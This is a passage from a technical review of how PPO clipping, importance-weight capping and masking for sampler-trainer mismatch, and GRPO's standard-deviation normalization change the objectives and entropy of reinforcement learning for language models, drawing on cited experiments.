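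$$A_{\max}\,G\;\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\max\big(|\pi(y \mid x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)|-c\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\;0\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $G$ is the largest possible size of the gradient of a token's log-probability. The sum includes only the part of each token's change that falls outside the range.

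Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training has moved them to 88%, 9% and 3%. With $c = 0.2$, the first two tokens are within their ranges. The third has gained 2 percentage points, which is 1.8 more than its range allows, so the sum is 0.018 and comes entirely from the rarest token. That token should have a weight of 0.03, but capping reduces it to 0.012. The bound doesn't cover PPO's mask, which reduces the weight to 0 if the response scored well and leaves it at 0.03 if the response scored badly.

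The bound is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. Wu and Xu also measured the bias when the policies differed only because different software ran the same model. In three configurations with 16-bit arithmetic, setting every ratio to 1 biased the gradient by about 3%, and limiting the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 left a bias of at most 0.15%. These figures are for a single gradient, and a small bias that always points the same way could still add up over thousands of updates.

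### Upper and lower limits push entropy in opposite directions

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It is zero if the policy always picks the same token and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce it, sometimes until the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

The average change in a token's probability when rewards are assigned by coin flip shows how clipping contributes. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, and that without clipping, the steps on one batch would multiply it by 1.5 if the response is rewarded and divide it by 1.5 if not. Suppose also that the probability stops exactly at any clipping limit it reaches.

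| Limits | After a reward | After no reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.08% |
| Upper only | 1.20% | 0.67% | 0.93% |
| Lower only | 1.50% | 0.80% | 1.15% |
| Both | 1.20% | 0.80% | 1.00% |

The upper clipping limit reduces the probability of rare tokens on average, while the lower limit protects them. When both limits are set to 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect.

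Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. With random rewards and one common form of the policy gradient, a small step changes the entropy $H$ by approximately

$$k\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big],$$

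where $k$ is a positive constant, $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token lies below the lower limit or above the upper one, and $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average surprisal, $-\log\pi$, of those tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal of all tokens. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy when the tokens it stops are rarer than average, and the lower limit raises entropy under the same condition.

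This condition usually holds for language models because one token tends to have most of the probability at each position. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. A policy close to uniform has no dominant token. When Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model, clipping had no consistent effect on its entropy.

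They also tested the result on a real network with correct rewards. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and its optimizer and took the second update with neither limit, one, or both. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016. In full training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit increased average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average accuracy of a single answer hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and single-answer accuracy to 35.6%. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard deviations for pass@32 were between 2.6 and 4.7 points, so its 5.0-point gain is more convincing than its 3.3-point loss.

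### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO could make a model better at mathematics even when rewards were assigned at random. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The model improved even though random rewards favor no response on average, which makes the average gradient on the first update zero.

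Their explanation is clipping bias. A token with a probability of 85% can rise all the way to 100% without being clipped, but if it falls below 68%, clipping prevents training from pushing it down further. Rewards that happen to favor the token therefore take full effect, while some that happen to count against it have none. Over many batches, this strengthens the model's existing habits, which here included reasoning in the style of computer code. If the explanation is right, clipping adds a preference for existing habits to the training objective, even though nobody put one into the reward.

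But the gains were narrow. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review also describes a rival explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems worked with correct rewards but was unstable with random ones.

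Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenge the clipping explanation. They trained the same Qwen model on coin-flip rewards with groups of 16 responses and a clip of 0.2. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped training signal is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clipping limit.

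That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares sizes without regard to sign. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is noise that averages zero, so a correction one seventeenth as large could matter more in the long run if it always pointed the same way. The experiments are stronger evidence. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, and some runs with clipping declined. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, as in the table above, but accuracy could improve in either case. In another model, a distilled Llama, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, but the gradients exploded at around step 150 and accuracy collapsed.

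Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because few of their responses are wrong, so few wrong answers receive a reward by chance. They calculate that if $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, the correct ones lose an average of $n(G-n)/G$ in total advantage when random rewards replace accurate ones. Accurate rewards would have given them exactly that total, so random rewards give them zero advantage on average, however strong the model. The argument helps explain why unlucky draws harm strong models less, but it leaves the source of the gains unclear.

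*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It started from 37 checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained each in eight runs with random rewards and four with correct ones. Each run had 500 updates on synthetic arithmetic problems. At the end of the main phase of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, early in a second phase with more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for this gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. It was the largest average gain from random rewards among the twelve checkpoints from that phase, and only two others gained more than 10 points on average. At the worst checkpoint, random rewards lowered accuracy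 by 11.8 points.

Clipping was rare in these experiments. In 55 earlier runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet some runs with random rewards still improved. In the later runs, only 0.24% of updates included any token outside the range. Mao and colleagues point out that *Spurious Rewards* also reports occasional successes without clipping. So clipping isn't necessary for the gains, although it may have contributed to them in the original experiments, which used other models and settings.

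Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. When they trained two checkpoints on the same responses with the same coin flips, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Updates that average to zero can still change a model's average behavior, because its answers don't depend linearly on its parameters. Part of the gain also depended on how answers were formatted. Fifteen random-reward runs from the second phase ended at 50% or more when the answer could appear anywhere in the response, but 11 of them scored zero when it had to be on its own line.

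*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as unresolved. Gains from training on random rewards are poor evidence that clipping adds an objective, because they also occur when clipping has no effect. The entropy results are better evidence of a consistent bias.

### Changing the path or the end point

With exact gradients, PPO's clipping doesn't change the points where training can settle, because its weights return to 1 with each new batch. If the ordinary policy gradient is not zero, the first update on the next batch follows it without clipping, so training cannot settle at that point. If the gradient is zero, the first update changes nothing, the ratios stay at 1, and the clip never becomes active. Unequal label weights in DPO, by contrast, move the minimum of the loss, so training longer brings the model closer to the wrong solution.

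Proving that training converges, and that it converges to a good policy, is harder. Park and colleagues cite work showing that PPO's clipped objective converges to points where the gradient is zero, and further proofs that it reaches the global optimum. These results suggest that clipping limits how fast the policy changes. Suppose the policy makes the best choice 1% of the time, and the probability of that choice rises by the permitted 20% with every batch in which it comes up. The probability passes 50% after 22 such batches, but if the run ends after ten, it has reached only 6%.

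Two things weaken this reassurance. First, real gradients come from small samples, and the clip cuts off lucky and unlucky updates unevenly, as in the coin-flip table. Second, the optimum may not be unique. Under random rewards every policy is equally good, so the reward doesn't oppose the drift in entropy. The problem is milder with a checker that gives every correct solution the same reward. If a problem has two correct methods, any mixture of them is optimal, and clipping can favor the more common one without lowering the score. A KL penalty toward the reference policy would make the optimum unique, but CISPO has none. Park and colleagues found the same entropy effects in random-reward training with a KL term, so a penalty doesn't necessarily remove them within a run of normal length.

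### From checkable answers to human preferences

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics or other tasks with verifiable rewards. The algebra also applies to human preferences, because the mask depends only on the ratio and the sign of the advantage. The upper limit will still stop rare tokens first, and the effects on entropy should have the same direction as long as one token dominates most positions. The gains from random rewards and the benchmark differences between GRPO, DAPO and CISPO don't carry over, because both were measured on questions whose correct answers are the same for everyone.

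A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so clipping has fewer ties to break than with a right-or-wrong checker. With enough training, the scores should determine which responses the policy favors. However, near-ties are common and training runs are short, so clipping may still influence the result. Clipping cannot act on annotators' preferences directly, because the reward model has already merged them into one score, but it could affect whose preferences the trained model serves. If a group of users likes a style that the reference policy seldom produces, and the reward model scores that style highly, the upper limit slows the spread of that style without slowing the spread of one that is already common. None of the experiments above measured this effect.

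Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply clipping to preference data in *Proximal Preference Optimization*. They multiply each response's DPO reward by its probability ratio, clip the ratios, and train on the difference. They tested the method on three preference datasets, including the human-labeled HH-RLHF, with models of up to about a billion parameters. It matched or exceeded DPO's preference accuracy and stayed closer to the reference policy when they reused the data many times. They also prove that the clipped objective falls below DPO's starting value by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the clip range divides this bound by four. The bound shrinks with the range because the proof assumes that every ratio stays inside it.

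That guarantee concerns the value of the objective, not the policy that maximizes it, and the argument about resting points doesn't apply here. If $s$ is a response's DPO reward and $\rho$ its ratio, the gradient of $\rho s$ when $\rho = 1$ is $(s+\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, whereas DPO has $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. These gradients differ even on the first update, before any clipping. For a rejected response, $s+\beta$ becomes negative once the response's probability falls below about 37% of its value under the reference policy, and the loss as written then raises that probability.

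## Mismatched sampler and trainer: capping or masking responses

PPO's clip has no effect on the first update of a batch if the policy being trained is identical to the one that produced the responses. In practice the two differ even then, because separate programs generate the responses and compute the gradients. The difference is tiny for most tokens but enormous for a few, so engineers cap or mask the resulting weights. The argument that PPO's clip doesn't change where training settles relies on the ratios returning to 1 with each new batch. It doesn't cover this capping or masking, because the mismatch is present from the first update.

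### Why the probabilities differ

An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates responses quickly, one token at a time. A training engine, such as Megatron, processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel and computes gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, identify this coarse rounding as the root cause of the mismatch. Rounding errors accumulate as a response gets longer.

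Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, so a small rounding difference can also change which experts they use. In *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with a dense one, which has no experts to choose between. The largest difference between the two engines' odds for a sampled token was a factor of about 8 in the dense model and more than 200 million in the mixture-of-experts model.

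The engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. These mismatches don't explain the whole gap, because even at positions where all the experts matched, the spread of errors was about three times as large in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense model. Different expert choices earlier in the text may account for some of the rest.

### Capping and masking the weights

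Let $m(y)$ be the probability of a response $y$ under the sampler, which is the model as the inference engine runs it, and let $p(y)$ be its probability under the trainer. Weighting each response by the exact ratio $p(y)/m(y)$ gives a gradient that is noisy but unbiased, if the sampler can produce every response that the trainer can.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1% under the sampler and 55%, 39% and 6% under the trainer. Their weights are 0.92, 1 and 6. A group of eight samples includes the third response only about 8% of the time, but each occurrence is weighted six times. That response accounts for 98% of the variance in the weights.

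Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces the weight with $\min(p/m,\,C)$ for some cap $C$. Masked importance sampling (MIS) keeps the weight if it is at most $C$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Multiplying these weights by the sampler's probabilities gives the implied targets:

$$\text{capping: } \min(p,\,Cm), \qquad \text{masking: } p \text{ if } p \le Cm, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

With $C = 2$, capping reduces the third response's share from 0.06 to 0.02, while masking removes the response. Once the shares are rescaled to sum to one, the capped response makes up about 2% of the target.

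The last column of the table shows how this affects learning when only the third response earns a reward and the baseline is the average reward of the sampled responses. It gives the average push on the third response's logit as a percentage of the push with exact weights.

| Rule | Weights | Third response's share | Push toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1, 1, 1 | 1% | 18% |
| Exact weights | 0.92, 1, 6 | 6% | 100% |
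| Capping at 2 | 0.92, 1, 2 | 2% | 34% |
| Masking above 2 | 0.92, 1, 0 | 0% | 1% |

For this response, masking is worse than no correction. The remaining 1% comes from the baseline. When the third response appears, it raises the group's average, so the other two fall below the average and training makes them less likely.

Neither rule depends on the reward. If the third response were the only wrong one, the push away from it would shrink by the same percentages. PPO's clip treats good and bad responses differently even when their ratios are the same.

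IcePop masks individual tokens and has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The version that Yu and colleagues tested keeps only tokens with ratios between 0.5 and 5, so it also removes tokens that the sampler produces more than twice as often as the trainer would. If a token had a probability of 6% under the sampler and 1% under the trainer, TIS and MIS would weight it down to an effective 1%, but IcePop would remove it.

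### Baselines stop being harmless

Capping and masking break the cancellation that normally keeps a baseline from changing the expected gradient. Suppose all three responses earn a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. With exact weights, the expected gradient is zero. With masking, training skips the third response when it is sampled but still raises the probability of the other two, so the third becomes less likely even though it earns the same reward.

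*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) proposes a different estimand for this situation, the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient of the log-probability. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change this covariance, and it equals the ordinary policy gradient when the weights are exact. If a single weight applies to the whole response, subtracting the group's average reward is enough to estimate the covariance without bias. In the example with equal rewards, this subtraction makes every advantage zero, so the model doesn't change.

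With a separate weight for each token, the group average is not enough. Han and Hu show that the estimate then includes an extra term,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{m}\Big(R,\;\sum_t \bar{s}(h_t)\Big), \qquad \bar{s}(h)=\sum_v m(v \mid h)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(v \mid h)}{m(v \mid h)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log p(v \mid h),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $h_t$ is the text before token $t$, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $f$ is the capping or masking rule. With exact weights, $\bar{s}$ is zero. Otherwise it is the push that the rule itself adds at that point in the text, whatever the reward. This push varies between responses, so subtracting one average reward from the whole group doesn't cancel it. Subtracting $\bar{s}(h_t)$ at each token does. That is feasible because it requires a sum over the vocabulary, not over all possible responses.

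### One weight per token or one per response

Even without a cap, the choice between token-level and sequence-level weights changes which objective's gradient training estimates. The sequence-level weight is the product of the token ratios over the whole response. Han and Hu show that it gives an unbiased gradient for the true objective, the trainer's expected reward. Token-level weights give an unbiased gradient for a surrogate objective. They correct for the difference between sampler and trainer in the probability of each next token, but not in how often the preceding text occurs.

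Suppose the sampler starts 1% of responses with "However", the trainer would start 6% that way, and both assign the same probabilities to all later tokens. A sequence-level weight of 6 applies to every token in such a response. Token-level weights give "However" a weight of 6 but each later token a weight of 1. The model therefore learns how to continue after "However" as if such responses made up 1% of the total, and more data would not change this.

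The surrogate is a good guide when the sampler and trainer policies are close, but it guarantees improvement only over the sampler. If the sampler solves 70% of problems and the trainer solves 72%, an update that lowers the trainer to 71% still satisfies the guarantee.

Sequence-level weights avoid this problem but become extreme in long responses. Suppose the errors in the log token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Masking responses with weights above 2 then drops 5% of sampled 25-token responses and 9% of sampled 400-token ones. Because the dropped responses have the largest weights, they account for 13% of the trainer's probability among the 25-token responses and 74% among the 400-token ones. Masking therefore shifts the implied target toward short responses, even if no length penalty was intended.

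Setting both a lower and an upper limit on the weight drops many more responses. When Yu and colleagues kept only responses with weights between 0.5 and 2, they dropped 95% of all responses, even though the average response had only about 300 tokens.

*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the cutoff to the geometric mean of the token ratios, so that one threshold can serve responses of different lengths. But if the errors are independent, they average out over a long response, so short responses are now more likely to cross the threshold. The responses that remain also keep their full weights, which can be very large for a long response even when its geometric mean is close to 1.

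### DeepSeek's mask depends on the reward

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mask that drops a response only if its advantage is negative and the current policy has diverged from the sampling policy by more than a threshold. The sampling probabilities come directly from the inference engine, so the divergence includes both the mismatch between the inference and training engines and the changes from earlier updates on the same batch. The report argues that models benefit most from learning from their own mistakes, while bad responses from a very different policy can mislead or destabilize training. The mask stabilized some otherwise unstable runs.

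Because the mask depends on the reward, it can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose 50% of all responses to a prompt are correct, but only 20% of one type are. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, so the average advantage for this type is −0.3. If all responses of this type exceed the divergence threshold, the mask removes the wrong ones. Counting those as zero, the average becomes +0.1, and training makes this type more likely even though it is correct less often than average.

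How often this happens depends on which responses exceed the threshold. A divergence estimated from the sampled tokens is large for responses that the current policy makes much less likely than the sampler did, so the mask works like PPO's lower limit applied to whole responses. The next batch removes the divergence caused by earlier updates, but not the divergence caused by differences between the engines.

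### Effects on stability and accuracy

Qi and colleagues tested several corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could solve all of them, a reliable training method should approach 100% accuracy. In BF16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Token-level capping reached 82% and 88% before it collapsed too. With sequence-level masking, training didn't collapse, but it was slow and accuracy reached at most 95%.

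*P1-VL* reports the same pattern for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on physics problems. Training collapsed without a correction, capping postponed the collapse, and sequence-level masking prevented it. These results are good evidence that masking can stabilize training, but they don't show that the stable run had the right target.

Yu and colleagues compared more methods on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and averaged its accuracy over five math benchmarks and three random seeds.

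| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token capping at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Sequence capping | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Sequence masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Calibrated capping | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

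Calibrated capping, their own method, varies the cap with the token's probability. It came first on all three models, but they had tuned its settings on the first model and used default settings for its competitors. Many of the other differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. Token capping on the first model, for example, had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across seeds. The runs lasted only 87 steps and the uncorrected ones didn't collapse, so this comparison provides little evidence about stability in longer training.

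### When a rule affects few tokens

The direct distortion from capping is limited by the probability it removes, which is the sum of $p - Cm$ over the responses where this difference is positive. This total can be small even when the probability of a particular kind of response changes a lot. In the three-response example, capping removes 4 percentage points, all from one response, which loses two-thirds of its probability.

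The share of tokens a cap affects is a poor predictor of how much it harms accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen1.5-MoE, a cap of 2 affected 0.8% of tokens and a cap of 1.13 affected 4.3%. The cap of 1.13 reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. Calibrated capping affected nearly as many tokens, 3.8%, but had the highest accuracy.

The two rules affect different tokens. If the trainer's odds for a token are $d$ times the sampler's, the ratio of the probabilities is

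$$\frac{p}{m} = p + (1-p)\,d.$$

With $d = 3$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with a trainer probability of 99%, but 2.88 for one with 6%. A fixed cap of 2 changes only the second, even though the engines' odds differ by the same factor for both. Like PPO's upper limit, the fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. Calibrated capping limits $d$ instead, to 3.3 in these experiments, which caps the ratio at $1 + 2.3\,(1-p)$. If the three responses in the example were single tokens, the third would make up about 3% of the target instead of 2%.

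The failure at 1.13 shows that a bias affecting few tokens can do serious damage when it recurs in every update, but it doesn't isolate the cause, and the results varied widely between seeds. Raising the smallest weights did similar harm, reducing accuracy to 6.0%. That change could have reduced the noise only slightly, since ratios below 1 contributed just 0.04% of the variance.

All these accuracy results come from problems with checkable answers. In training on human preferences, a direct bias against one group of annotators seems unlikely, because rounding errors have no obvious connection to who labeled a comparison. But some of these rules give less weight to long answers or unusual wording, so they could indirectly disadvantage a group that prefers such responses. None of these studies tested for this indirect bias.

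### Removing the mismatch at its source

If the sampler and the trainer assign the same probabilities, every ratio is 1, so capping and masking do nothing and the target doesn't change. Qi and colleagues come close to matching the probabilities by running both in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16 also has 16 bits but rounds eight times more finely. In their measurements, the switch made the sequence-level mismatch about 24 times smaller.

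Training in FP16 reached 99% accuracy on the 1,460 problems and 39% on AIME 2024, where sequence-level masking in BF16 scored 34%. With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, and even the plain policy gradient with exact sequence-level weights worked well. Training in BF16 while generating in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but it made generation nearly three times slower.

Reducing the mismatch also solves what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap, which no reweighting can solve. Even exact weights optimize the trainer's version of the model, but users get responses from the inference engine's version, which differs slightly. In the example where only the third response is right, the trainer's version is right 6% of the time and the sampler's only 1%.

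FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, and its largest value is about 66,000. Small gradients can round to zero, so training software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues expect that very large models may need further engineering to keep numbers within FP16's range.

The evidence that FP16 helps mixture-of-experts models is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that it made training more stable and more accurate with all three algorithms they tried on a 30-billion-parameter model. In Yu and colleagues' shorter runs, it improved average accuracy by no more than 0.3 points over no correction. It also did not shrink the largest disagreements between the engines on Qwen1.5-MoE. FP16's finer rounding makes the sampler and trainer less likely to choose different experts, but they still can. Routing replay prevents this by making the trainer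 use the experts that the sampler chose.

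## GRPO and DAPO: how normalizing and filtering change which prompts count

Even when the sampler and the trainer agree exactly, GRPO gives some prompts more weight than others because it divides by each group's standard deviation. DAPO also discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, but this changes the training target less than the division does.

### The objective behind the division

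Suppose an automatic checker gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Without the division, the average policy gradient on this prompt is proportional to $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so training raises the average success rate. A reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and in a very large group the measured standard deviation is almost exactly that. GRPO's average gradient is then

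$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, as Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$.

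The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ determines how much an increase in a prompt's success rate counts. It is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time, so an extra percentage point counts 2.3 times as much on the very hard or very easy prompt. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising another's from 50% to 54%.

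Davis and Recht also derive the objective for groups of any size $G$. Let $\varphi_s$ be the difference between the advantage a response gets if it is right and the one it gets if it is wrong, when $s$ of the other $G-1$ responses are right. The weight on progress is the average of $\varphi_s$ over the possible values of $s$:

$$w(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\varphi_s\binom{G-1}{s}p^{s}(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", omits the division by the standard deviation. A correct response's advantage is then always $1-1/G$ higher than if it had been wrong, whatever the other responses are, so every prompt has the same weight and the objective is proportional to $p$. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over only the correct responses and skips prompts that have none. Its objective is close to $\log p$, which puts much more weight on hard prompts and less on easy ones. The table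 gives the weight each method puts on a prompt, relative to its weight on a prompt with a 50% success rate.

| Method | Objective | Weight at 5% success | Weight at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | Between $p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 responses | Close to $\log p$ | 3.4 | 0.5 |
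| Rejection sampling, very many responses | $\log p$ | 10 | 0.5 |

The effect of GRPO's normalization depends heavily on group size. In groups of two or three, every group with both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales all gradients equally and doesn't change the objective. In groups of eight, no prompt can have more than 1.43 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate, whereas the large-group formula puts no upper limit on this ratio.

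### The shift on a real set of problems

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how large the shift would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. For each problem, the dataset records how many of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B were right, and Bay and Yearick used that fraction as $p$. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. For problems with success rates between 40% and 60%, the share is 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

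With groups of eight, the shift is much smaller. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts with starting success rates taken from Big-Math. The share for very hard and very easy prompts was 14.3% with Dr. GRPO and 17.0% with GRPO. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the simulation tests the formulas but not how a language model learns.

The shift is small because very hard and very easy prompts seldom produce both right and wrong answers in the same small group. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. This happens with probability

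$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G},$$

which is 66% for a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, compared with 59% of groups of four and 17% of groups of 64. For 11% of the problems, Llama's 64 attempts were all right or all wrong, so larger groups would rarely help.

### When prompts compete

The choice between $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and $\log p$ matters when the model can't improve on one prompt without getting worse on another, or when training stops early. On a single prompt, the choice doesn't change the best policy, because all three increase with $p$. Davis and Recht point out that it also doesn't change the optimum if the model can solve every prompt with certainty.

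One reason prompts compete is that the model can't tell them apart. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, imagines a class of problems that look alike to the model, although the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The model must use the same probability $q$ of answering A for all of them. Its average success rate is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$. The arcsine objective is also highest at $q=1$, because $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt{1-q}$ always add up to $\pi$, so raising $q$ adds more to the objective from the 70% than it removes from the 30%. Of the three objectives, only $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, is highest at $q = 0.7$, where the model still answers B 30% of the time.

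With more than two answers, dividing by the standard deviation can change the optimum. If three answers are equally common, average success is one third however the model splits its probability between them. GRPO's arcsine objective is 1.23 if the model splits its probability evenly and 1.05 if it always gives the same answer, so GRPO favors the even split. But in Fan's example, where the answers have shares of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, GRPO and Dr. GRPO both put all the probability on the most common answer.

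This calculation also applies when people type the same prompt but want different answers, if one person judges all the responses in a group. When 70% want A and 30% want B, GRPO and Dr. GRPO both learn to give only A. Rejection sampling with many responses would give B 30% of the time.

Experiments on math have found that the division has little immediate effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The standard run reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs with Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The gap is no larger than the variation between random seeds, and the runs are too short to show where training would eventually settle.

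### Should hard prompts count for more?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends giving hard prompts extra weight. When an answer can only be right or wrong, $p$ is the likelihood that the model assigns to the right answer, and ordinary supervised training maximizes the average logarithm of the likelihood. That logarithm can be written as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

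where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximizing average success keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most for hard prompts, where the model may fail many times in a row. The paper's method, MaxRL, adds more of these terms as the group grows. In practice, this means dividing by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation.

MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks when used to train Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. In a maze-solving task, training without any division did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with four.

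These results support extra weight on hard prompts, but GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered. The MaxRL paper suggests this may be one reason GRPO makes a model's answers less varied. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to average success. The choice depends on which quantity a team wants to improve. To maximize the share of users' questions that the model answers correctly on the first try, a team should maximize average $p$ over the questions that users actually ask. If users can try many times and check the results, more weight on hard prompts makes sense.

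In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is never more than 0.5 when rewards are right-or-wrong. This at least doubles every step, so some of GRPO's lead may come from faster training overall.

Hard prompts seem to contribute less to training mainly because they produce too few usable groups. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics problems, using groups of eight and five random seeds. They studied 156 hard prompts that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. These prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for a group of learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. When a hard prompt did contribute,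 the average factor from dividing by the standard deviation was 2.84, about 17% larger than the 2.43 for easy prompts, which is far too small a difference to make up for contributing less than half as often.

The hard prompts improved at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Having too few usable groups can't fully explain the slower improvement, because 22% of the hard prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

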